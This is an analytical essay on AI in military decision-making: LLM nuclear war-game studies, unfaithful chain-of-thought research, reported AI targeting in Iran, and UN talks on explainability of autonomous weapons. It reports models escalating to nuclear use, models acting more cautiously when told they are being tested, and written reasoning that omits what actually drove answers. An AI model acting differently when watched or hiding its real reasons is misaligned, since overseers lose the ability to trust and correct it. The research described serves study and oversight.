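Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three much more capable models against one another: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced its own move and then chose its actual move, which could differ. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

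At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one of the games (95%). All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the simulation's random accidents turned a lesser attack or threat by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of its eight games against other models.

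Payne argues that the stated reasons were more than rationalisations. The models had to write their assessments before they chose, and Claude's stated refusal to go beyond nuclear threats to all-out war matched its conduct. But some evidence counts against this view. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 accurately described how its position was deteriorating and then kept choosing restraint. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and, in the same turn, threatened a strategic nuclear attack. An officer who read that admission could have been reassured by the model's apparent caution just as it was about to act recklessly.

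The game's design limits what these results show. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The prompts also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the story. The 95% figure is therefore not a forecast for real crises. The change in GPT-5.2 matters more for approving a system, because a reviewer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it safe.

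Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, from the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, with different countries in the decision-maker's role, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were more common, and the combined rate of nuclear threats and use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Averaged across the models, the combined rate was 31% when the country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States.

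The answers were also unstable. The model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation was chance, because the models picked their words partly at random and the researchers shuffled the order of the options. A commander who asked only once would not see that the answers vary. Each answer came with a short rationale. The rationales for a nuclear threat and a diplomatic protest may both sound sensible, but neither can explain why a model gave different answers when the facts were the same.

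The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format did not allow requests for more information. Jensen and colleagues also tested general-purpose models without the documents, instructions and software that a military would add, so a deployed system could behave differently.

A model could also behave differently in a headquarters because nobody has told it that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model received forecasts in which five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, were either low or high. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." This sentence lowered the average rating from about 21 to 7, and the ratings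 fell for all 20 models. Good results on a test that looks like a test are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a headquarters. The finding does not prove that any model was trying to deceive anyone, and few real evaluations would tell a model so bluntly that it is being tested.

Because the prompts covered every combination of the five facts, Chupilkin could also tell from the ratings how much each fact mattered, without asking the models for their reasons. The chance of success was the most influential fact for 17 of the 20 models when the prompt lacked the extra sentence, and civilian victims were the most influential for 12 when the prompt included it. This kind of experiment explains a model's general tendencies rather than a single answer, but it does not depend on the model explaining itself accurately.

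### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness by planting a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning left them out. A 2025 Anthropic study applied the same idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

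Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The average was 53.9% for hints that relied on the models' tendency to agree with the user. The commander's remark about the convoy is a hint of this kind, so if the same rate held, the reasoning would omit the remark in nearly half the cases where it changed the answer.

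In a simple keyword count, acknowledgements of the hint appeared in the models' written reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only about 28.6% of the time. Software that displayed only the final answer would therefore hide most of them. The measured rate also depends on how the cases are classified. Young cites earlier work in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A law that required, say, 80% faithfulness would therefore also have to specify the classification method.

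Even reasoning that omits nothing can mislead a reader about which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied small models solving maths problems. They restarted a model 50 times from each step of its working and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one example, two steps suggesting a possible error in the earlier working looked equally important. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the working were only partly able to identify the important steps.

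The same experiment weakens Payne's argument, which relies on the order in which the model writes. When Du and colleagues switched on one model's reasoning mode, the share of responses that were already likely at the first step to end correctly rose from 24% to 61%. In those cases the model had mostly settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning that appears to lead to it.

Written reasoning is still useful. Du and colleagues' *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes reasoning models as more faithful than other models, though far from perfect. It also cites findings that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model cannot reach the answer without it, as in a long calculation. Advice on whether to fire may not require such reasoning, because a model can give a fluent opinion on a war without working anything out. The situation does not seem to be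 improving. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

### What is known about the operations against Iran

The United States and Israel began large-scale strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Official statements about the role of AI have been brief. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the command used a variety of AI tools "to assist human experts in a rigorous process". He said the tools helped with the first screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification, but he would not name the tools or the companies behind them (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to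 speed Iran operations*).

Everything more specific comes from press reports based mainly on unnamed sources. People familiar with the operations told Manson that the tools included the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and intelligence platform, and that Anthropic's Claude was among the language models installed on it. The government had just ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over the terms of use. The Washington Post's sources said the system proposed hundreds of targets during the preparations, supplied exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). The Guardian reported that it also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike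 planning in Iran war*.

If these reports are right, the software did considerably more than screen data, but they do not show which parts of the work the language model did. Maven uses more than 150 data sources, and its other programs may have found or ranked many of the targets. The reports also do not show what analysts saw beside each recommendation, how long they spent on it or how often they rejected one. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether any explanation was available or anybody used it.

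Early in the war, a missile hit a school in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 165 deaths, though The Decoder noted that nobody had independently verified the figure, and the US military said it was looking into the reports. The early coverage did not establish whether an AI recommendation had played any part. To find out, an investigator would need the data, the software version and the recommendation as they stood when somebody approved the strike. Asking a language model afterwards why it had recommended a target would only produce new text, which might have nothing to do with what caused the recommendation.

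### Speed, volume and the "flash war"

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds. They had struck 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first-day rate exaggerates the time pressure, since planners could have reviewed many of the targets before the war began, but it gives a sense of how much work a serious review would take.

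Suppose each target came with a 250-word explanation. One person could read all 1,000 in about 17 hours, and ten people could do it in less than two. But if an analyst needed half an hour to check each explanation against the images and other intelligence, checking them all would take 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 42 analysts. A large staff could manage that for a list prepared weeks ahead. For targets that appear during the fighting, thorough checking would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

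Some observers think people are already struggling. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the humans behind them might be unable to keep up. According to The Decoder, David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology, has warned of "cognitive off-loading", in which people who approve a strike feel detached from its consequences because a machine has done the thinking. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must still know when to question the machine's recommendations. An explanation could help them decide which ones to question, but only if it is short and mentions the recommendation's weak points.

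In a nuclear crisis, even finding time to read a model's output would be difficult. The models in Payne's games produced about 780,000 words, or nearly 1,200 per player per turn. That takes almost five minutes to read, and an officer handling a missile warning may have little more than that. A summary would be quicker to read, but it would also be generated text, and someone would have to check that it was faithful to the original.

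In the extreme case, the two sides' machines respond to one another before anyone can read anything. Paul Scharre and other analysts call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply before they recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Each program may follow a sensible rule, such as selling when prices fall, and the disaster comes from how the rules interact. An accurate explanation of one side's system would not reveal this danger, because it also depends on the other side's system, which neither the first side nor an outside reviewer can examine.

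Payne's simulation included a slower version of this problem. Random accidents sometimes made a player's action more violent than the player had chosen. Only that player knew it was an accident, so the rival saw a deliberate escalation. The player had a perfect explanation, but it was of no use to the rival unless the player shared it and the rival believed it.

The analogy with stock trading has limits. War is worse in one respect, because nobody can cancel a missile strike the way a stock exchange can halt trading and cancel transactions. But ships and aircraft take time to move, and a model's advice to a general takes effect only once the general approves it. The analogy fits automated cyber responses and air defence best, where limiting what the software may do without pausing for human approval would probably prevent more accidents than requiring an explanation of each step.

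### Advice and the human who decides

Rules about human control generally do not restrict software that only recommends a target or a response, because a person still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Commanders have always depended on advisers whose minds they cannot inspect, and people also invent reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. On this view, it would be odd to hold a program to a standard of self-knowledge that no staff officer meets. Hawkins's description of the tools in Iran as assistance for human experts fits this reasoning.

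*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that the debate about lethal autonomous weapons risks overlooking language models used in decisions about the use of force, including those that can only advise. Rivera and colleagues explain that leaving the formal decision to humans may not be much protection, because people who face a complex conflict and too much information may come to rely on the model and carry out its proposals with minimal deliberation. The model would then in effect be in charge. Jensen and colleagues point out that even where humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, models may still shape the assessments and options that leaders receive. A president given three options may not consider a fourth that the software left out, and an explanation of the three would not reveal the omission.

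The comparison with human advisers is partly fair, because a commander can't directly observe a colonel's reasoning either. But the commander can learn over years when the colonel's judgement is sound, and can ask another officer who is likely to disagree. If every headquarters uses the same model, its mistakes will appear in all of them at once. The harmonious discussions that Lamparth and colleagues observed also suggest that asking one model to play several advisers is a poor substitute for real disagreement.

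The objection to exempting advice is therefore strongest when staff have little time and many recommendations to review, and weaker for planning that takes months. A restriction could let language models find and summarise evidence that staff can trace to its source, but bar them from ranking targets or recommending force in roles where their advice could escalate a conflict. A developer seeking an exception should have to offer more than the model's own written rationale, and could run experiments like Chupilkin's on the finished system, changing one fact at a time to establish what its recommendations depend on.

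## The explainability clause in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Nobody can read an explanation before it fires, whereas a language model's advice passes through an officer before anyone acts on it. In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Diplomats have since twice added explainability to draft international rules and then removed it.

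They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to agree on "elements of an instrument", meaning the building blocks of possible future rules, without deciding whether those rules would be binding. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026.

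### From foreseeing effects to explaining them

The ICRC's argument begins with duties commanders already have under international humanitarian law (IHL). They must direct attacks only at military targets, call off an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone against a radar station next to a farmhouse. To judge whether the attack is proportionate, the commander has to estimate the danger to the people in the farmhouse. If the drone might instead attack a bus three kilometres away, for reasons nobody can foresee, the commander cannot rely on that estimate.

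Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. The ICRC reasons that people cannot limit effects they cannot foresee. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports two provisions on this basis. One would ban the use of autonomous weapons with unforeseeable effects, and the other would require autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In the ICRC's view, together they would put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

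This reasoning leads to predictability more directly than to explainability, because a commander might learn to foresee what the drone will do without knowing how it works, like the dog handlers in Wood's comparison. Supporters of an explainability requirement therefore need further arguments, and several countries offered them at the group's last session, in September 2026. (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) provides transcripts, but speech-recognition software produced them and they are not official records, so individual words may be wrong.)

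Brazil argued for predictability and reliability because of the duty to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, and for explainability and traceability because of accountability. Pakistan likewise argued that unless engineers built explainability and traceability into a system, states could not investigate incidents or hold individuals responsible afterwards. Italy gave the more technical reason that people who understand how a system reaches an outcome can look for biases in it and correct them, which is useful even before the weapon has hurt anyone.

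The ICRC's 2021 wording is somewhat unclear about what people must be able to explain. Read literally, it covers the weapon's effects, such as the destruction of the bus, and not how the weapon works. But if a neural network chose the target, an explanation that leaves out how the weapon works, such as "it classified the bus as a radar", explains very little.

### How the wording changed

In den Bosch worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions dated 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025. Earlier drafts included the explainability requirement, since France later welcomed its "reintroduction". The requirement is missing from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025.

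Two related provisions remained in the December text. The first forbade states to use an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Under the second, states should test the weapon and train its users to ensure that people understand its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. Another measure would have prevented a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation. This would help keep the weapon in use close to the version that engineers had tested, though it would not make a neural network less opaque.

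The missing terms came back in the summer of 2026. The table follows the requirement from December to the group's final report.

| Version | What states should ensure |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | People understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. None of the four terms appears. |
| Draft report, July 2026 | The functions that identify, select and engage targets are "adequately" predictable and reliable. The weapon is also traceable and explainable. |
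| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | These functions work in a predictable and reliable manner, and the weapon's functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable. "Adequately" is gone. |
| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | The weapon works in an "adequately reliable" manner and is predictable and traceable. "Explainable" is gone. |
| Final report, 4 September 2026 (chair's summary) | People can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. |

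None of these versions would have prohibited an unexplainable weapon. The explainability requirement was in a paragraph on what states "should" do, and Norway pointed out that this made it non-binding. The ICRC had asked for a prohibition in 2021, so supporters of explainability were now defending a much weaker measure. The ban on unforeseeable effects was worded as a prohibition throughout.

### What the United States and Russia objected to

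The United States objected to the clause on legal grounds. On 2 September its delegate told the group that there should be no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because IHL contains no such rule. Commanders have to comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and in the American view understanding the weapon matters only because it helps them do so. The United States proposed replacement text under which states would test autonomous weapons to assess their reliability, so that people could understand them and use them in compliance with the rules on attack. The proposed text left out predictability, traceability and explainability. The next day the delegation said that it would prefer to delete the whole clause, and that keeping any of its concepts would take quite a bit more work.

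Russia complained that nobody had said what the terms meant or how states would apply them in practice. It offered to help define them but would not accept a text that merely mentioned them. This criticism is fair, though definitions might not have won Russia over. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction on these weapons and wanted states to choose their own methods of human control.

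China, India and Israel also opposed an explainability requirement, according to the United Nations transcript. China wanted to keep only "reliable", to avoid interfering in countries' domestic affairs. India was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable" but did not know what the other two terms would require of a weapon's designers. Israel had similar doubts about those two terms, and worried that requiring predictable effects would imply more certainty than the law does.

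All five of these states have nuclear weapons. Pakistan also has them, but it was among the strongest defenders of the clause. France and Britain would have kept explainability in a modified form. Mexico, Peru, Spain, Chile, Austria and Belgium were among the other states that wanted to keep the clause.

The American point about existing law is correct, since no general rule of IHL obliges a state to understand a weapon for its own sake. But Ireland replied that IHL is "a floor, not a ceiling", and both Ireland and the ICRC noted that the convention's protocols go further than the general rules. Amended Protocol II, which covers mines, sets technical requirements that commanders could not have derived from the general duty to protect civilians. Its annex requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more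 than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days.

The mine rules also partly support Russia's complaint. Engineers can lay a large number of mines, wait, and count how many still work. The explainability clause contained nothing that could be counted in this way, and researchers disagree about how to measure explainability, so a state could have claimed to comply on almost any evidence.

### Words without agreed meanings

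Several states hoped to make the clause acceptable by adding a qualifier. Turkey argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and that nobody can guarantee it for any complex system, including one that people operate. France thought that total explainability might be neither possible nor necessary, and suggested "adequately" or "sufficiently", words from the group's 2023 report. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, Australia agreed, noting that the terms have separate technical meanings and saying it mattered that a weapon was predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and comply with IHL. Norway thought a qualifier was unnecessary because nobody reading the clause in good faith would think it demanded certainty.

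In den Bosch had removed "adequately" in August because he considered it ambiguous. The clause could seem to demand the impossible without the word, but including it would let each state decide for itself how much explanation was adequate. One state might want to know which features of an image led to an attack, while another might accept a list of the targets on which the engineers had trained the system.

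The United Kingdom discussed the meanings of "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" in more detail than any other state. Its delegate said that none of the three terms had a distinct legal meaning, although all were in wide technical use. In the British account, traceability generally means being able to reconstruct a system's development, the origin of its data and the decision logic behind its outputs, rather than being able to trace an attack back to a responsible person. Because this is so close to explainability, Britain suggested using only "explainable". It also proposed that the weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. This was the only proposal that specified who needed the explanation, though it still covered everyone from the programmer to the commander.

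Others had something different in mind when they spoke of traceability. A joint statement by Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security treated it mainly as record-keeping. They suggested that states keep operational logs detailed enough to review how a weapon had functioned. On 3 September a delegate from Nottingham University proposed definitions of all four terms, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon:

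- Traceability is recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- Reliability is the probability that the weapon and its anticipated effects will be correct.
- Predictability is reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use.
- Explainability is understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in the same conditions.

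These definitions show that Russia's demand could be met, but they leave the hardest question open because the definition of explainability does not mention why the weapon behaves as it does. An operator who learns that it attacks tanks and ignores lorries might claim to understand its behaviour, but that is hardly different from being able to predict it.

The choice of definition could decide whether a weapon complies. A drone might store every camera image, every score its neural network produces and the time of every shot. An investigator could then replay the attack, so the drone would be traceable in Nottingham's sense, but could not learn from the log why the network gave a bus a score of 0.97 as a military vehicle. The drone would therefore not be traceable in the British sense, which includes the decision logic. The revised draft of 3 September dropped "explainable" but kept "traceable",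 so under Nottingham's definition states had agreed to keep logs, while under the British one they had kept most of the explainability requirement.

### What remained in the final report

When In den Bosch presented that revision, he said he knew that some delegates did not accept the terms as part of IHL or share an interpretation of them. The United Nations transcript of the morning session records another small change, which would require states to ensure that people can understand the weapon, rather than that they do, because understanding is difficult to guarantee. The American proposal of the previous day had also used "can be understood".

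Pakistan, Chile, Peru, Austria and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots regretted the loss of "explainable". Most of them accepted it for the sake of agreement, but resisted losing the rest of the clause. Pakistan could not see how states would ensure accountability without traceability, and Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with IHL without being able to predict a weapon's effects. The United States and Israel still wanted to delete the clause. With little more than a day left, In den Bosch set it aside for further work.

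The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. The text was not public when AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement. A few days later, at the preparatory meeting, In den Bosch summarised the text. He explained that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, but he did not mention explainability.

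The delegates from Utrecht had argued on 2 September that earlier wording of this kind already covered explainability. That reading is generous, because a military could meet the requirement by testing a weapon thoroughly and teaching its crews where it works and where it fails, without anyone learning how the weapon's network recognises a target. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey also put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Without those, outsiders would find it very hard to check any state's claim to understand its own weapons.

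The ban on unforeseeable effects also faced opposition. The United States called it unclear and saw no need for a new prohibition where existing ones applied. Israel wanted to delete "anticipated" and forbid only the use of weapons whose effects cannot be limited. It argued that the law requires reasonable efforts to estimate civilian harm from the available information, and that unexpected things often happen in battle. Austria replied that the ban had long been in the text and reflected existing law.

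Israel is right that a commander does not break the law merely because something unexpected happens. But Additional Protocol I's proportionality rule requires attackers to compare the civilian harm an attack "may be expected" to cause with the advantage "anticipated" from it, so the law already depends on their being able to look ahead. The disagreement is about whether foresight should be a separate condition for using a weapon or only part of judging each attack.

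The ban seems to have survived in some form. Hours before the adoption, Turkey listed paragraph 32, which had contained the ban the day before, among the paragraphs that used "must" to express obligations. But Turkey did not quote the paragraph, and the numbering of some other provisions had changed overnight. Turkey also understood the "must" paragraphs as only restating each state's existing obligations.

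### Unforeseeable effects and unexplainable workings

If the text no longer requires explainability but still bans unforeseeable effects, it matters whether that ban covers the same weapons. For example, a flying munition might use a neural network to recognise warships, even though its engineers cannot explain why the network accepts one ship and rejects another. A separate, simple program could keep the munition inside an area of open sea 20 kilometres across and make it crash into the water after 30 minutes.

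Suppose a commander knows from other sensors that the area contains only one enemy frigate, and that nothing else can enter it within the half hour. The network may fail to recognise the frigate, but then the munition will just land in the sea. Its effects are foreseeable and limited, even though its workings can't be explained. A ban on unforeseeable effects would allow this attack, while a ban on unexplainable weapons would forbid it without making any civilian safer.

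The result changes when the commander sends the same munition into a busy strait with 40 civilian vessels. Suppose that in tests the network mistook one civilian vessel in 500 for a warship. If it examines each vessel once and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − (1 − 1/500)⁴⁰ ≈ 7.7%

A commander could weigh that figure against the value of the target. But if haze, or a type of ferry missing from the training data, raises the error rate to one in 20, the chance of at least one mistake is about 87%. The commander has foreseen the effects only if the strait resembles the test conditions, and it is difficult to know which differences matter when the network is opaque. If engineers had found that the network relied heavily on the shape of a ship's mast, they could have checked whether any local ferries had similar masts.

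An explanation is therefore most useful where the surroundings do not limit the harm. The ban on unforeseeable effects could take account of this because it applies to the circumstances of use, not to a type of algorithm. Its weakness is that the attacking state decides for itself whether it can foresee the effects. A military with good test results could claim to have anticipated the effects in the strait and deploy the munition there. The draft did not provide for an independent reviewer, who might disagree.

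Much would then depend on the quality of the tests, because they are almost the only evidence of what an opaque weapon will do. The December text called for "realistic simulations", but the chair removed "realistic" in August because delegates could not agree on what it meant. Mexico, Australia and Ireland wanted the word restored. Mexico argued that tests must reproduce the unpredictability of real combat, and the delegates from Utrecht warned that looser wording would allow tests in a narrow range of environments.

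People can also understand a weapon completely and still not know whom it will kill, as the ICRC's landmine example showed. A rule that required only explainability would permit landmines, but a ban on unforeseeable effects could prevent their use near a village. If states can adopt only one of the two rules, the ban on unforeseeable effects protects civilians more directly.

It does much less to prevent escalation. In the first attack, the commander might foresee that the munition will sink the frigate, and sinking it might still bring the enemy's allies into the war. If a neutral country's warship entered the area after all, a mistaken attack on it might harm no civilians but start a second conflict. IHL regulates how parties fight, and an attack can comply with its rules on protecting civilians while making a war much larger.

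The draft's scope excludes most of the other systems that could cause escalation. The December text covered combinations of weapons and technology that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. A missile-warning network does not engage targets, and a language model that recommends targets leaves the attack to others, so even the strongest version of the clause would not have applied to either. A government worried about escalation would have to add a requirement for explanation to other rules, and the failure to agree on what that requirement means suggests that the same dispute would arise there.

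### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group had recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse its elements and decide how the work should continue. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

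The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Governmental experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations rejected "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference used "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

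Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one, a step 163 states had urged in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. It again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly.

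Supporters of explainability can try to bring it back under the new mandate. Ireland had wanted the terms in the September report so that "our successors" could carry them forward, and Chile had described that report as a starting point. Those successors can draw on the definitions Nottingham proposed and on Britain's attempt to specify who needs an explanation. But the convention still works by consensus, so they will need the agreement of the five states that opposed an explainability requirement in September.

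## How armed forces' own rules treat opaque models

The United States told the UN talks that it did not want an abstract requirement to understand a weapon system, but its own armed forces have had a similar requirement since January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but it does not require anyone to reject a weapon that does not meet this requirement.

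The United States, Britain, NATO and China have published no rule that bars algorithms that nobody can explain from military use. They rely instead on some mixture of testing, record-keeping, training and human control, and mostly leave officials to decide how much explanation is enough.

### From "traceable" to "explainable"

The American wording goes back to five ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how engineers developed it and the military operates it. People must also be able to inspect the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. The team behind the radar network could meet this principle by recording where the radar returns came from, who labelled them and how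 the training and tests went. An auditor could check these records without learning why the network gave one track a score of 94%.

The department added the word "explainable" when it revised the 2012 directive. Scharre (2023) noted that the passage was new and linked it to the spread of deep neural networks since 2012. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, thought the revision as a whole clarified American policy rather than substantially changing it. On explainability, however, the revision went beyond clarification, at least on paper, because the 2020 principle does not mention explaining anything.

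The requirement is weaker than it looks. Designers need only provide what is "appropriate", given the possible consequences if the weapon attacks the wrong target or an intruder interferes with it. Officials can therefore demand more of a weapon that could start a war than of one that could do only minor damage, but they can also demand very little. The technology must be explainable *by* relevant personnel, and an engineer might satisfy this by describing how the network learned from its data. Operators are entitled only to an interface that makes clear which actions the system will perform and what state it is in. They would know that a weapon was searching for a target, but not why it had picked one ship over another.

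### One weapon through the approval process

Suppose the US Navy wants to buy the flying munition from the earlier example, which uses a neural network to recognise warships. Officials must first decide whether it is semi-autonomous or autonomous. If an operator selects a particular frigate or flotilla and the munition only homes in on that target, the munition is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. But if the operator only tells it to attack a certain class of warship, the munition selects the target itself and is autonomous.

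Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior review, including those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks while an operator supervises. An air-defence battery like Patriot could qualify, although a mistake by such a battery could easily escalate a crisis. The munition is an offensive weapon, so it needs two approvals, each from three senior officials.

| Stage | Who decides | Where someone could ask for an explanation | If nobody can give one |
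|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The Navy | The directive requires technology that relevant personnel can explain | The Navy should support only systems that meet the directive's standards, but it judges this itself |
| Review before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | They check that the way the weapon selects targets takes account of the risk to anything else nearby | They can refuse, or accept a plan for testing |
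| Testing | The Navy, and for major programmes the department's operational test office | Testers must analyse unexpected behaviour | Testers can run more tests |
| Legal review | Military and department lawyers | They need to know whether forces can use the weapon lawfully | They can object, but no rule says they must |
| Review before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | They check that training helps crews understand the weapon's functioning and limits | They can refuse, or accept good test results |

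The reviewers use two checklists of seven items. Neither includes the explainability requirement, though other requirements from the same paragraph do appear, such as cybersecurity and an understandable interface. The checklists cover explainability only indirectly, through an item on consistency with the ethical principles, which include "traceable". Three conscientious officials could therefore approve the munition without asking what its network uses to recognize a ship.

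But all three officials must agree, so any one of them could hold up the weapon until somebody supplied that answer. The directive does not say when an official should do this. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews. The design requirements would still apply, but no senior official outside the Navy would have to check that they were met.

After fielding the munition, the Navy has to monitor it and test any changes. A substantially different algorithm needs new reviews. Retraining the network on pictures of local ferries might or might not count as a substantial change. With an opaque model, it is hard to infer how much the behaviour has changed based on the size of the change in the weights.

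The directive does contain one route to a stricter standard. It requires the under secretary for research and the department's chief AI officer to write "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the ethical principles into practice. Those requirements could, for example, make a developer identify which features of a ship the network relies on and show how its error rate changes when those features are missing. A tester could then fail a system for not being "traceable."

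### What the January 2026 memo changed

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

The public text of the memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, repeals no part of Directive 3000.09 and does not mention the directive or human judgment. Five months later, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, still described the 2023 directive as current and quoted its words on human judgment. The memo has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot rule out a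 change there.

The memo put pressure on the directive in several ways. It created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Because the directive is departmental policy, the board appears able to waive its reviews and its explainability wording. The under secretary for research and engineering, who set up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and told the chief AI officer to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo.

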